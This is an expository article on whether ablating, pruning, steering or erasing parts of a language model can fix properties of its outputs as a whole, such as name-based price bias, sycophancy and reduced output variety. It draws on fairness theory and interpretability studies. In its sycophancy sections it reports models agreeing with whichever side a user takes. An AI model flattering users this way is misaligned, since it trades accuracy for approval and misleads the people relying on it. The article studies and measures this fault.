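# Can removing parts of a model fix properties of its outputs as a whole?

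## What is a population-level property, and what counts as removing a component?

A population-level property of a language model is a property of many outputs taken together that can't be determined from any single output. Examples include demographic bias, a high rate of sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy), and a loss of variety in what a model writes. Some researchers try to fix such faults by finding the part of the network that seems responsible and removing it.

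*Breaking Down Bias* (Ma, Salinas and colleagues, 2025) studies a clear example of a population-level property. The researchers gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, a prompt in which the user wants to buy something (a bicycle, a piano, an oven) from a named person and asks what initial offer to make. Only the seller's name changed. Americans mostly read some of the names as Black, such as Jamal Washington, and others as white, such as Hunter Becker. The researchers ran each prompt 100 times. On average, the model suggested lower offers for sellers with Black-associated names.

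The model's average offer is lower for Jamal than for Hunter, but a reader who saw one conversation at a time would never notice. An offer of 150 dollars for a used bicycle is reasonable whoever owns it, and on some runs the model will produce a higher figure for Jamal.

### From a prompt to a distribution

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the network computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The probability of the whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. So for any prompt, the model assigns a probability to every possible output. These probabilities form its output distribution, and a user sees one draw from it. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa,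 Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) defines a language model this way, as a probability distribution over all sequences up to some maximum length. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before each draw. At zero, the program always takes the most likely token, so the output no longer varies.

Between the prompt and the probabilities lies a stack of layers (32 of them in Llama-3-8B). Each token carries a long list of numbers, its activations, and every layer reads that list and adds something to it. Researchers single out four kinds of component in this machinery:

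- An attention head moves information between tokens. It computes weights for how much each token should draw on each earlier one. Heads are how a seller's name, early in the prompt, can affect a price that comes later.
- A neuron computes one number from the activations and writes a fixed pattern back in proportion to that number.
- A direction is a line in the space of activations along which some concept varies. A common recipe takes the average activation over texts that have the concept and subtracts the average over texts that lack it.
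- A feature is a unit found by a sparse autoencoder, a separate tool that rewrites activations as a sum of a few more interpretable parts.

Researchers began using features because many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things at once. That reason now looks weaker, because Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that ordinary neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do. A similarly small number of either accounts for a given behaviour.

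### Ways of taking something out

Ablation removes a component's influence while the model runs, by setting the component to zero or to a neutral value such as its average. Pruning permanently removes neurons, attention heads or weights. Both can use the same arithmetic. For example, Ma and colleagues pruned neurons by setting their activations to zero. They pruned an attention head by zeroing its values, the content it moves between tokens, so that the head adds nothing regardless of its attention weights.

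Steering adds a chosen vector to the activations, or subtracts it. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, gives a typical recipe. Take the model's average activation just before it disagrees with a user, subtract the average just before it agrees, and call the result v. Then, as the model generates text, replace each activation A at the chosen layer with

A + αv

where α sets the strength. People often describe this as removing sycophancy, but it is removal only in a loose sense. Suppose that an activation has 3 units along some unwanted direction. Ablating the direction leaves 0. Subtracting 5 units leaves −2, which is a push towards the opposite behaviour. And on an input where the unwanted quantity was absent to begin with, ablation changes nothing while subtraction still leaves −5. Steering applies the same shift whether or not there was anything to take away.

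A fourth operation, erasure, edits activations so that a given attribute, such as gender, can no longer be read from them. It does not require finding the right neuron or head, because it targets the information rather than a particular component.

### Rates, gaps and spread

Population-level properties come in three kinds, and the arithmetic of each affects what removal could do about it.

A rate is the share of outputs that meet some description. Give each output a score s of 1 if it does and 0 if it does not. Over n outputs the rate is

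r = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

If a model agrees with 620 out of 1,000 false claims, its rate of false agreement is 0.62.

A group gap is a difference between two averages, with everything but the group held equal:

g = (average for group A) − (average for group B)

Prices for pianos and for chairs are on different scales, so Ma and colleagues divide the gap by the standard deviation of the outputs within the groups, which gives a standardised gap. If offers average 180 dollars for one group and 200 for the other, with a standard deviation of 34, the standardised gap is −20/34, or about −0.59. They measured the same average gap before any pruning, but it is not typical, because they had tried 30 products and kept the ten with the largest disparities. Even with a gap of that size, the two groups' offers overlap a great deal. If the offers follow roughly bell-shaped curves, a random offer to a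 Black-named seller will be higher than a random offer to a white-named one about one time in three.

A gap also depends on the prompts used to measure it, so "the model's racial gap" is shorthand for a gap on some stated set of inputs. *What's in a Name?* (Salinas, Haim and Nyarko, 2024), an earlier audit by some of the same researchers, ran 42 prompt templates with 40 names, 100 times each, for 168,000 responses, mainly with OpenAI's GPT-4. Names associated with Black women drew the least favourable advice. But when the prompt included a relevant number, such as the estimated value of the car for sale, the disparities vanished in most of the scenarios. The measured gap also depends on the form of the answer. Salinas and colleagues asked for prices and probabilities because they suspected that an audit before theirs had missed biases by asking yes-or-no questions.

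Spread is how varied the outputs are. The standard measure is entropy. If a model gives answer i with probability pᵢ, then

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

and e raised to the power H is the effective number of answers. Four equally likely answers have an entropy of 1.39 and an effective number of exactly 4. If one of the four takes 85% of the probability and the others 5% each, the entropy drops to 0.59 and the effective number to 1.8. All four answers are still possible, but the model behaves as if it had fewer than two.

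Free text needs one more step, because two stories almost never match word for word. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) describes labeling each story by its content and computing the entropy of the labels. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) instead uses the Vendi score, an effective number of outputs calculated from how similar they are to each other. Two identical outputs count as 1, two wholly unrelated outputs as 2, and two with a similarity of 0.6 as about 1.65. With 16 outputs per prompt, the average score for Olmo 3, an open model family, fell from about 3.4 to about 1.8 over post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant.

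Different measures of variety can give opposite results. On a story-writing task, Karouzos and colleagues found that variety of wording in one line of assistant models rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The models had learned to tell similar stories in more varied wording.

Each output counts as 1 or 0 toward a rate, regardless of the other outputs, so a researcher can collect the outputs that score 1 and look for components that were active in them. The same is true within each group when the property is a gap between groups, but whether a 150-dollar offer for a bicycle widens or narrows the gap depends on which group the bicycle's owner belongs to. For entropy, a single output has no score of its own. A story about a lighthouse keeper can be perfectly good, and it is a problem only if the next nine stories are also about lighthouse keepers.

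### Requirements on each output and requirements on the whole

Khalifa and colleagues, whose method sets such properties directly by training the model towards a specified distribution, distinguish between pointwise and distributional constraints. Requiring every text to be about sport is a pointwise constraint, while requiring half the texts to mention a female character is a distributional one. In their notation, both are averages of a yes/no feature, with a target of 1.0 for sport and 0.5 for female characters. An average can reach 1.0 only if every text has the feature, so the sport constraint can be checked one text at a time. A single text can't meet or miss the 0.5 target, because that target is a proportion of all the texts.

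When the target for a rate is 0 or 1, each output that violates it is a fault that someone might trace and remove. But if the target is 0.5, so that half of the texts should include a female character, a text without one is not an error. A model that always included a female character would miss the target by as much as a model that never did.

Computer scientists drew the same distinction when they tried to specify secure software. In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) describe a program by the set of all its possible runs. Some requirements apply to each run separately, such as "never write to the network after reading a file". They call these trace properties, and a program satisfies one if every run does. They call requirements that apply only to the whole set hyperproperties. One of their examples is an average response time under one second across all runs. Whether a slow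 run is acceptable then depends on how long the other runs take. Another is noninterference, a confidentiality rule that the actions of users with secret clearance must not affect what ordinary users observe. Checking it means comparing runs with and without the secret actions, which is close to how an audit compares Jamal with Hunter.

Clarkson and Schneider also show that deleting behaviour is safe for trace properties and unsafe for many hyperproperties. If every run obeys a rule, then every run in a smaller set obeys it too. But suppose a program outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, choosing freely among the three. It satisfies the policy that its possible outputs do not depend on secrets, because it can output 0 or 1 whatever the secret is, so someone who sees a 1 learns nothing for certain. If we delete the first two options, the program always outputs the secret. Every remaining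 run was acceptable before, but the program now violates the policy. So removing behaviour from an acceptable system can leave an unacceptable one. Some hyperproperties do survive any deletion, however, and removing a neuron from a network is different from removing runs from a program.

A pair of runs is enough to refute some hyperproperties. *CertiFair* (Khedr and Shoukry, 2022) applies this to neural networks that classify people, using the rule that similar individuals must get the same decision. Showing a violation takes two similar people with different decisions, so one person's case is never enough. To search for violations, the paper combines two copies of the network into a larger one that takes a pair of people as its input, which turns the rule into an ordinary property of single inputs. One such violation is proof because these classifiers always return the same decision for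 the same person. A language model samples its answers at random, so a single pair of different offers could be due to chance.

### Why one sycophantic answer is often a comparison

Sycophancy is sometimes nearly visible in a single output, as when a user asserts that the Earth is flat and the model agrees, though ignorance would look the same. On matters of opinion, a single output can't reveal it.

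Buchan tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 25 topics, presenting each topic twice with the user on opposite sides. When the user said books are better than movies, the model agreed 90% of the time, which a normal test would count as heavy sycophancy. But when the user said the reverse, the model disagreed about as often, because it had a stable preference for books. On seven of the topics, including cats against dogs and tea against coffee, the model agreed with whichever side the user took, with average agreement of 93%. Buchan scores each topic by the lower of its two agreement rates, so a model with a firm view scores near zero even if it often agrees with one side.

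Other recent tests of sycophancy also rely on a comparison. In its test on moral disputes, *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) counts an answer as sycophantic if the model absolves the person who posted the story when the online community did not, or if it absolves both sides when each presents the same dispute in turn. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) first establishes the model's independent verdict on a user's opinion or action by taking the majority answer to five differently worded prompts. It then checks whether that verdict shifts in the reply the user would receive.

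A reported sycophancy rate is often an average over comparisons, and its structure is closer to a gap between two groups of users who hold opposite views. An intervention that merely makes the model agree less will lower the agreement rate measured in only one group, but it may leave the model just as dependent on what the user thinks.

### How many outputs it takes

Nobody observes an output distribution directly. Researchers draw a sample, and the sample has noise in it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the arithmetic for language models. For a yes/no score, the standard error of a rate is

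√( r(1 − r) / n )

For a rate near 50% measured on 1,000 outputs, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points. The standard error of the gap between two such groups is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, or 2.2 points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, about 4.4 points either way, so a measured gap of 3 points is consistent with no gap. Getting the margin down to 1 point would take about 19,000 outputs per group.

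Testing a repair is harder than finding a fault because it means comparing two measurements, the gap before the repair and the gap after. With fresh samples of the same size each time, the margin of error on the change is about 6.2 points. Miller recommends using the same questions both times and analysing the differences question by question, which requires nothing extra and usually reduces the error.

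These figures assume that the outputs are independent, and often they are not. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one. The same caution applies to 1,000 outputs that come from ten prompts run 100 times each. The repeated runs give a precise estimate of the gap on those ten prompts, but they don't show how large it would be on other prompts. Lowering the temperature is not a safe way to reduce the noise either. In one of Miller's examples, a model whose true score is 67% at normal temperature scores 75% at temperature zero, because every answer that was more likely than not becomes certain. The distortion would be worse for a measure of spread, since temperature zero eliminates the spread.

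Many of these studies use a second language model to judge whether an output is sycophantic or biased, and the verdict can change with the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, accounted for this variation and found that the usual standard errors were 53 to 70% too small in applications to safety and political ideology. If the same held for the example above, the margin of 4.4 points would be between about 9 and 15 points. That probably overstates the uncertainty in a difference between groups, because a judge that is too strict with both groups alike changes the difference little, but the concern is fair for rates.

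### The question, and the case on each side

A population-level property is a quantity measured over a model's outputs on a set of inputs, such as a rate, a gap or a spread. Someone chooses a target for it, either zero or a value from a reference distribution such as equal shares or official statistics. The question is whether removing one component, or a small set of them, brings the quantity to its target, keeps it there on inputs that weren't used to find the component, and leaves the model's other behaviour about the same. The last condition matters because a network so damaged that it ignores its input also has no gaps between groups.

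Removal might be expected to work because the network produces the whole distribution, so any gap must come from the network. In the offer experiment the prompts differ only in the seller's name, so whatever makes the prices differ has to start at the name and pass through heads and neurons to the price. Blocking every such route would make the two distributions identical and the gap exactly zero. This nearly proves that removal can work for gaps, but it leaves open how many routes there are and what else they carry. For rates, refusal (the tendency to decline harmful requests) is an encouraging precedent. Buchan cites work by Arditi and colleagues suggesting that refusal depends on a single direction across many models. If it does, sycophancy might too.

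One argument against removal is that a model can have a population-level property without having a part dedicated to producing it. The pathway through which a seller's name affects the price may also let the model refer to the seller correctly two sentences later. Ma and colleagues brought the gap near zero when they chose neurons for one product at a time, but did less well with neurons chosen on other kinds of request, and concluded that there is no universal "bias neuron". Finding a distinction inside a network also does not guarantee being able to act on it. Buchan's steering vector sharply reduced sycophantic agreement but also made the model less likely to agree that the Earth is round, even though the two kinds of agreement look different in the model's activations.

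Target rates between 0 and 1 raise a separate difficulty. Removing a component changes a rate by however much that component contributed, so there is no reason to expect the result to be, say, 50%. Steering has an advantage over ablation here because its strength can be adjusted until the rate reaches the target, but someone has to measure the output distribution to find the right strength.

Spread, meaning how much a model's answers vary, is the hardest property to explain in terms of removing a component. When answers become too alike, something seems to be missing, and it is not obvious what one could remove to restore the variety. Karouzos and colleagues tried suppressing step-by-step reasoning in models that had learned it, but on almost every task the answers stayed as uniform as before. They concluded that the loss of variety lies in how training changed the weights. Those weights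 could still contain a removable cause, such as a component that concentrates probability on one answer, but someone would have to find it.

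## What can removal guarantee in principle?

Removal provably closes group gaps in one case, when the model's activations carry no information about which group a person belongs to. Every decision computed from those activations then has the same selection rate (the share of a group that gets a yes) for every group. Most of the trouble with removal comes from how hard this condition is to meet.

### No information, no gap

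Let A be a person's group and let Z be the activations at some layer after erasure. "Z carries no information about A" means that Z has the same distribution in every group. Let S be the set of all activations to which the rest of the network responds with a yes. Then for any group a,

P(yes | A = a) = P(Z in S | A = a) = P(Z in S)

The last expression does not depend on the group, so the selection rate is the same for all groups. If the model samples its answers, each Z has a probability of yes instead of a definite answer, but the average probability is still the same for every group because the distribution of Z is the same.

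The argument holds no matter what the rest of the network computes. It also covers every other property of the outputs, so the groups would get the same average price and the same variety of answers. The argument is an instance of the data-processing inequality, a theorem that processing data cannot add information to it. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) applies the theorem to erased activations in this way.

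The premise requires Z to include everything the later layers can use. In a prompt about Jamal's bicycle, many tokens after the name may carry traces of it, and erasing the trace from one token leaves the others. "The same distribution" also always refers to a particular population. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) proves that this dependence is unavoidable, because only decision rules that give everybody the same answer have equal selection rates on every possible population. Suppose that erasure leaves a loan model with one usable fact, whether the applicant owns a home, and that half of each group does. Lending to homeowners then gives equal rates. At a branch where 70% of one group's applicants own homes and 40% of the other's do, the same model's lending rates differ by 30 percentage points.

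Replacing every activation with the same constant always erases an attribute perfectly, but it destroys everything else as well. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives an upper limit on how much information can survive perfect erasure. If the activations determine the group label, the limit is the original information minus the information in that label, which is one bit for two groups of equal size. This limit is not always attainable, and the information that survives may not be the useful part. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) proves that an ideal eraser keeps everything else, but only by assuming that everything else is statistically independent of the attribute. If a person's occupation partly predicts their gender, no method can erase all the information about gender and keep all the information about occupation.

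In experiments, erasing one attribute from a model's activations sometimes damages information about others. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, ran about 400,000 short biographies through BERT, an early language model from Google. Before erasure, a nonlinear classifier could identify the subject's gender from the activations 99.4% of the time. After erasure by several methods, it managed 54 to 59%, when guessing alone gets 53.5%. But accuracy at predicting the subject's occupation fell from 80% to between 51 and 66%. On a set of tweets, two of the same methods cut accuracy at predicting the writer's race (as inferred from dialect) from 88% to 54%, while accuracy at predicting whether the tweet was happy or sad fell by only two points. This is probably because the tweet data was balanced so that race and mood were unrelated, whereas gender and occupation are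 related in the biographies. The damage may also shrink as models improve. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, found that erasure did less damage in more capable language models, whose activations keep different attributes better separated.

### Exact erasure, but only for linear classifiers

Nobody has a general way to make a real network's activations exactly independent of an attribute. Simai and colleagues' guarantee holds if training reaches two ideal conditions, and they acknowledge that training may not reach them. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) conjecture that hiding an attribute from every nonlinear classifier without doing other damage is intractable unless one knows in detail how the data arose. They therefore aim only to hide the attribute from linear classifiers, and their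 method does this completely.

A linear classifier computes a score by multiplying each number in an activation by a fixed weight and adding up the results. The average score over a group equals the score of the group's average activation. So if two groups have the same average activation, every linear score has the same average in both. Conversely, if the group averages differ in some coordinate, that coordinate is a linear score whose average differs between the groups.

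Belrose and colleagues prove the stronger result that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess at the group if and only if the group means are equal. This holds for any convex loss, including the standard training objectives. Equal means are enough because, by convexity, replacing every activation with its group's average cannot raise the classifier's average loss. If the group averages are equal, this replacement makes every activation identical, so the classifier can only make the same guess for everyone.

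LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) makes the means equal while moving the activations as little as possible, in mean squared distance. If μ is the average of all activations, the edited version of an activation x is

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P keeps only the part correlated with group membership, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. Subtracting the result removes only that part. With two groups, that part is a single direction. When Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech labels from BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while iterative nullspace projection, an older method that removes one direction at a time, removed 360.

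A nonlinear layer can still tell two groups apart when their mean activations are equal. Suppose that along some direction, group A's activations are −1 or +1 and group B's are −3 or +3, with both signs equally common in each group. Both groups average 0, so LEACE has nothing to remove. Yet a rule that selects everyone above 2 picks nobody from group A and half of group B. A layer that computes the absolute value identifies the group every time, and two simple neurons are enough to compute it.

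Belrose and colleagues prove that LEACE gives "statistical parity" for linear classifiers, meaning that the groups' average scores are equal. As the same example shows, the groups' selection rates can still differ once a threshold is applied to those scores. Ravfogel and colleagues prove a bound on selection rates under a stricter condition. If the groups are equally large and no linear yes/no rule can guess the group more than ε better than chance, then the two groups' selection rates under any such rule differ by at most 2ε. In the example, the rule "above 2" guesses the group correctly 75% of the time, 25 points better than chance, and the selection rates differ by 50 points.

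That bound fails once there are more than two possible answers. Ravfogel and colleagues give an example with four clusters of points, one in each quarter of a square. Group A occupies the top right and bottom left, and group B the other two. Both groups have their average at the centre, and no straight line separates them. But a classifier with four labels can assign one to each quarter, and the label then reveals the group. On the BERT biographies, after a linear erasure that worked well against two-way classifiers, they found classifiers with four to eight labels that recovered gender completely. They had trained those classifiers to reveal gender, so an ordinary classifier might reveal much less. Still, a language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of many thousands, which is far more labels than these classifiers had.

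One response is to erase again after every layer, which removes any nonlinear trace that has become linear before the next layer can use it. Belrose and colleagues did this with part-of-speech information in Meta's LLaMA 7B. The model's prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. So repeated linear erasure can strongly affect a deep network, though they did not measure gaps between groups in this experiment.

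### Which gap should be zero?

The fairness literature calls equal selection rates demographic parity. An alternative is to require equal true positive rates, meaning that the same share of qualified people in each group is selected. Hardt, Price and Srebro introduced this rule as "equal opportunity" in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). Their stricter rule, equalised odds, also requires that the same share of unqualified people in each group is selected. As *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018) explains, the motivation was that demographic parity rules out even a perfectly accurate classifier when a larger share of one group is qualified.

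Suppose two groups each have 100 applicants, with 60 qualified in the first group and 30 in the second. An employer who can rank applicants perfectly takes the best 45 from each group, so the selection rates are equal. But the employer has accepted 75% of the first group's qualified applicants (45 of 60) and 100% of the second group's (30 of 30), along with 15 unqualified applicants from the second group.

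The employer has made 15 mistakes in each group, and no rule with equal selection rates does better overall. If the employer selects s people from each group, with s between 30 and 60, it makes at least 60 − s mistakes in the first group and s − 30 in the second, which add up to 30. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) states the general result that, under demographic parity, at least one group's error rate is no less than half the difference between the groups' base rates (their shares of qualified members). *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) shows that the better a method removes information about group membership from a model's internal representation, the larger the combined error must be.

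The employer could satisfy both rules, but only by choosing badly on purpose. Accepting 48 of the 60 qualified applicants in the first group and 24 of the 30 in the second gives true positive rates of 80%. To equalise the selection rates, the employer must then add 24 unqualified people from the second group while turning away six qualified ones. Equalised odds makes things worse. If T is the share of qualified applicants accepted and F the share of unqualified, equal selection rates require

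60T + 40F = 30T + 70F

which holds only if T = F, so that being qualified makes no difference.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan found a similar conflict for risk scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). A score is calibrated if, among people with a score of 0.7, 70% are qualified, whichever group they belong to. They also ask that qualified people have the same average score in both groups, and that unqualified people do. Call those averages y and x. Calibration makes the scores in each group add up to its number of qualified people, so in the example

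60y + 40x = 60 and 30y + 70x = 30

The only solution is y = 1 and x = 0, which is perfect prediction. With equal base rates the two equations would be the same, and the conflict would disappear.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved a similar result for yes/no decisions. When base rates differ, an imperfect classifier that satisfies equalised odds cannot make decisions that mean the same thing in both groups. If the employer accepts 80% of the qualified applicants and 20% of the unqualified ones in each group, 86% of those accepted from the first group are qualified, but only 63% of those from the second.

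These results apply to every method, including retraining and setting the output distribution directly, so they don't count against removal in particular. *Fair Representation* (2021) states that the incompatibility comes from the definitions of fairness, not from any technique. The incompatibility doesn't apply in an audit where the prompts differ only in a seller's name, because the two groups then have equal base rates by design.

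Someone must decide which gap matters before removal, and closing one gap does not guarantee closing another. LEACE equalises average linear scores, which does not guarantee exactly equal true positive rates. On the BERT biographies, Belrose and colleagues found that LEACE reduced the typical gap between men's and women's true positive rates from 0.198 to 0.084, while occupation accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. When they refitted the occupation classifier to the erased activations, the gap rose again to 0.158.

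### One adjustment and many contexts

Another limit is that an edit can bring the average gap to zero without making the gaps in individual contexts any smaller on average. Suppose a model's group gap is +10 points in one context and −6 points in another, and the two contexts are equally common. The average gap is +2. An edit that shifts the gap by −2 everywhere brings the average to zero but leaves gaps of +8 and −8, so the average size of the gaps, ignoring their sign, is still 8 points. If the first context later makes up 80% of use, the overall gap becomes +4.8 points.

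More generally, suppose that context i has a gap gᵢ and that one unit of an edit changes it by eᵢ. Closing every gap with a single strength α requires

gᵢ + αeᵢ = 0 for every i

One number can satisfy all these equations only if the edit's effects are proportional to the gaps. Removal works perfectly under the same condition. If one component produces the gap in every context, more strongly in some than in others, its effects are proportional to the gaps, and ablating it closes them all. Whether an edit's effects are proportional in practice is an empirical question, and some of the evidence on steering is discouraging. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) reports that the standard kind of steering vector shifts behaviour in the wrong direction on many inputs, which would mean that even the signs of the effects vary.

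In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) found a real case of gaps that cancel overall, in image models applied to 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. They wanted to share the models' activations so that others could detect pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), without revealing which patients had a chest tube, a sign of past treatment. The two are strongly related: 88% of the images with a tube show a pneumothorax, against 11% of those without. After LEACE, tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. The erasure had appeared to work because, across all patients, a classifier for tubes did worse than guessing from the diagnosis alone.

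He and colleagues prove that this had to happen. As long as the diagnosis remains linearly readable, the higher rate of pneumothorax among patients with tubes will push their average activations away from those of other patients. Making the overall averages equal therefore requires an opposite difference between patients with and without tubes who have the same diagnosis. Their alternative method removes up to two directions instead of one. It equalises the averages within each diagnosis but not overall, and recovers most of the diagnostic accuracy lost with LEACE. Even if diagnosis and tubes were unrelated, removing one direction might not be enough, because tubes could affect the activations differently in each group of patients.

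### Deleting the commonest answer

Removal can make a model's answers more varied without producing the distribution someone wants. Suppose a model gives four answers to a question with probabilities 0.90, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01. The effective number of answers, a measure of variety, is about 1.5. Deleting the most common answer and rescaling the others gives 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, which raises the effective number to about 2.5. But the model can no longer give the deleted answer, which may well have been the best one, and the remaining answers keep their old ratio of 6 to 3 to 1, regardless of what ratio someone wanted. Doubling the temperature from its normal value would raise the effective number further, to about 2.8, and keep all four answers.

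Removing a component does not always delete an answer, and the case for removal is stronger when the component only makes one answer more likely. Suppose that the four answers had probabilities of 0.40, 0.36, 0.18 and 0.06 before post-training, and that post-training added a component that multiplies the odds of the first answer by 13.5. This produces the collapsed distribution above, and ablating the component would restore the original one, with an effective number of 3.4. In general, this can work only if the excess probability comes from something that can be separated from the rest of the model, and if the distribution that remains without it is the one people want.

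Unlike steering, deletion also offers only a finite set of options. A network with n removable components has 2ⁿ versions, each with its own rate of, say, agreement with false claims, and the target rate may fall between the available ones. In practice, there are usually enough versions to choose from. Llama-3-8B has 1,024 attention heads, so removing different sets of heads gives about 10³⁰⁸ versions. It is much harder to find one that has the right rate and still works well.

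Steering can reach the rates in between, because output probabilities change continuously with steering strength, which can itself be varied continuously. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) measures how steerable a behaviour is by the slope of a line relating steering strength to the model's preference for that behaviour. Ablation can give the same control if researchers scale a component down partway. With either method, a single strength can set only one rate, so the problem of setting rates across many contexts remains.

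### Predictions for rates, gaps and spread

If these arguments are right, removal should work best when the target rate for a behaviour is 0 or 1 and the behaviour depends on a component that does little else. Deletion should reach a target in between only by luck. Steering should reach it on the inputs used to tune the steering strength, but miss it on inputs where the same strength has a different effect.

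Linear erasure should shrink gaps but not reliably close them, because the model's later layers are nonlinear. Editing a single component should work well in the context where researchers found that component and less well elsewhere, unless the same mechanism causes the gap in every context. An average gap near zero is weak evidence of success until researchers check each context separately. When the attribute is entangled with the task, erasing more of it should reduce accuracy.

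The arguments support removal least when the goal is to fix the spread of a model's answers. Removal may raise the effective number of answers, because almost anything that weakens a dominant answer does so. It is much less likely to make the answers match a chosen reference distribution, unless training added a separable preference on top of a distribution that was already right.

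## How does a network behave after a part is removed?

Removing a component from a network changes the activations that later layers receive. Those layers' outputs then change too, often in a way that makes up for part of the loss. Interpretability researchers call this compensation self-repair. Removing a component therefore does not subtract exactly that component's contribution from the output, as it would if the rest of the network stayed the same.

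### Self-repair

Before a model produces probabilities, it gives every token a score called a logit. A component's direct effect is how much its own output adds to a token's logit, with everything else held fixed. Its total effect is how much that logit changes when researchers ablate the component and let the outputs of later layers change as a result. One would expect the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because removing an important component should also disrupt the later layers.

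*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that when one layer of a 7-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model is removed, later layers usually compensate partly for the loss. The researchers used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They ablated one layer at a time by replacing its output with its output from other prompts, and measured the change in the logit, or score, of the model's original top answer. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more. Some late layers of neurons, which normally lower the top answer's score, also lowered it by less. When the removed layer was in the middle of the network, these two effects together restored about 70% of the lost score. The model compensated even though it was trained without dropout, a method that switches off random parts of a network during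 training and had been suggested as the cause of this behavior.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied single attention heads on ordinary text, rather than whole layers on factual prompts. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the network has repaired 0.3. They found such repair in several model families, but it was partial and very uneven. For the same head, the network repaired almost nothing on some tokens and overcompensated on others, so that the prediction improved without the head.

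They also identified two mechanisms:

- Some later neurons partly cancel what earlier components write. If a head adds x and a neuron that depends on it subtracts 0.7x, the net contribution is 0.3x. Deleting the head also ends the cancellation, so the logit falls by only 0.3x.
- Models rescale their final activations to a standard size. Removing a head usually shrinks the activations, so the rescaling amplifies whatever is left. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this accounts for up to about 30% of self-repair, which makes that part a side effect of arithmetic and not a backup system.

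Something similar happens in undamaged networks. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven open model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. When they scaled up a layer's contribution, the next layer's opposing output grew roughly linearly. When they deleted the contribution, the next layer sometimes wrote part of it back, especially early in the network, though this may be a separate mechanism.

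These experiments measured the scores of single tokens, not bias or sycophancy. But uneven repair makes it harder to fix a property of the outputs as a whole. Suppose one component causes the entire price gap between two groups of sellers in every context, which is the ideal case for removal. If the network restores 70% of the component's contribution for bicycles and 20% for pianos, removing the component closes only 30% of the price gap for bicycles and 80% for pianos.

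### Necessary and sufficient parts

A component is sufficient for a behaviour if adding or strengthening it produces the behaviour, and necessary if the behaviour disappears without it. Removal works only on necessary components, whereas steering can work with components that are sufficient but not necessary.

GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has components that are sufficient but not necessary for a behaviour. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", certain attention heads copy the name John to the end. When researchers ablate these heads, other heads later in the network do the copying, so the behaviour largely remains. Rushing and Nanda showed that these backup heads also start copying names if they receive the input that the first group normally gets.

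If adding a vector makes a model flatter its users, that direction can produce flattery. The model's ordinary flattery may arise another way, so only an ablation can show whether the direction is necessary. If ablating a component has no effect, the component may be irrelevant or it may have a backup. Ablating components in combination can distinguish these cases, but Llama-3-8B's 1,024 attention heads form 523,776 pairs and far more groups of three.

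Finding that a part is necessary for a behavior is also not useful if the model needs that part for almost everything it does. For example, deleting an early layer may end a model's sycophancy because the model can no longer write sentences.

### The replacement value

Ablating a component means replacing its output, commonly with zero, its average output, or its output on a random other input (resampling). In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish two kinds of damage this causes, deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of the information the component carried about the input. Spoofing is damage from the replacement value, which may make the model treat the input as a different one, or may be inconsistent with the other activations in a way that never occurred in training.

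Optimal ablation replaces a component's output with the constant that does the least damage. On the Mary and John task in the smallest GPT-2, it caused 33% as much damage for the median component as using the average value, 18% as much as resampling and 11% as much as using zero. All four replacements discard everything the component carried about the input, so at least 89% of the damage from zeroing a typical component came from the choice of zero. If a gap shrinks after zero ablation, this disruption may be the reason, rather than the removal of whatever caused the gap.

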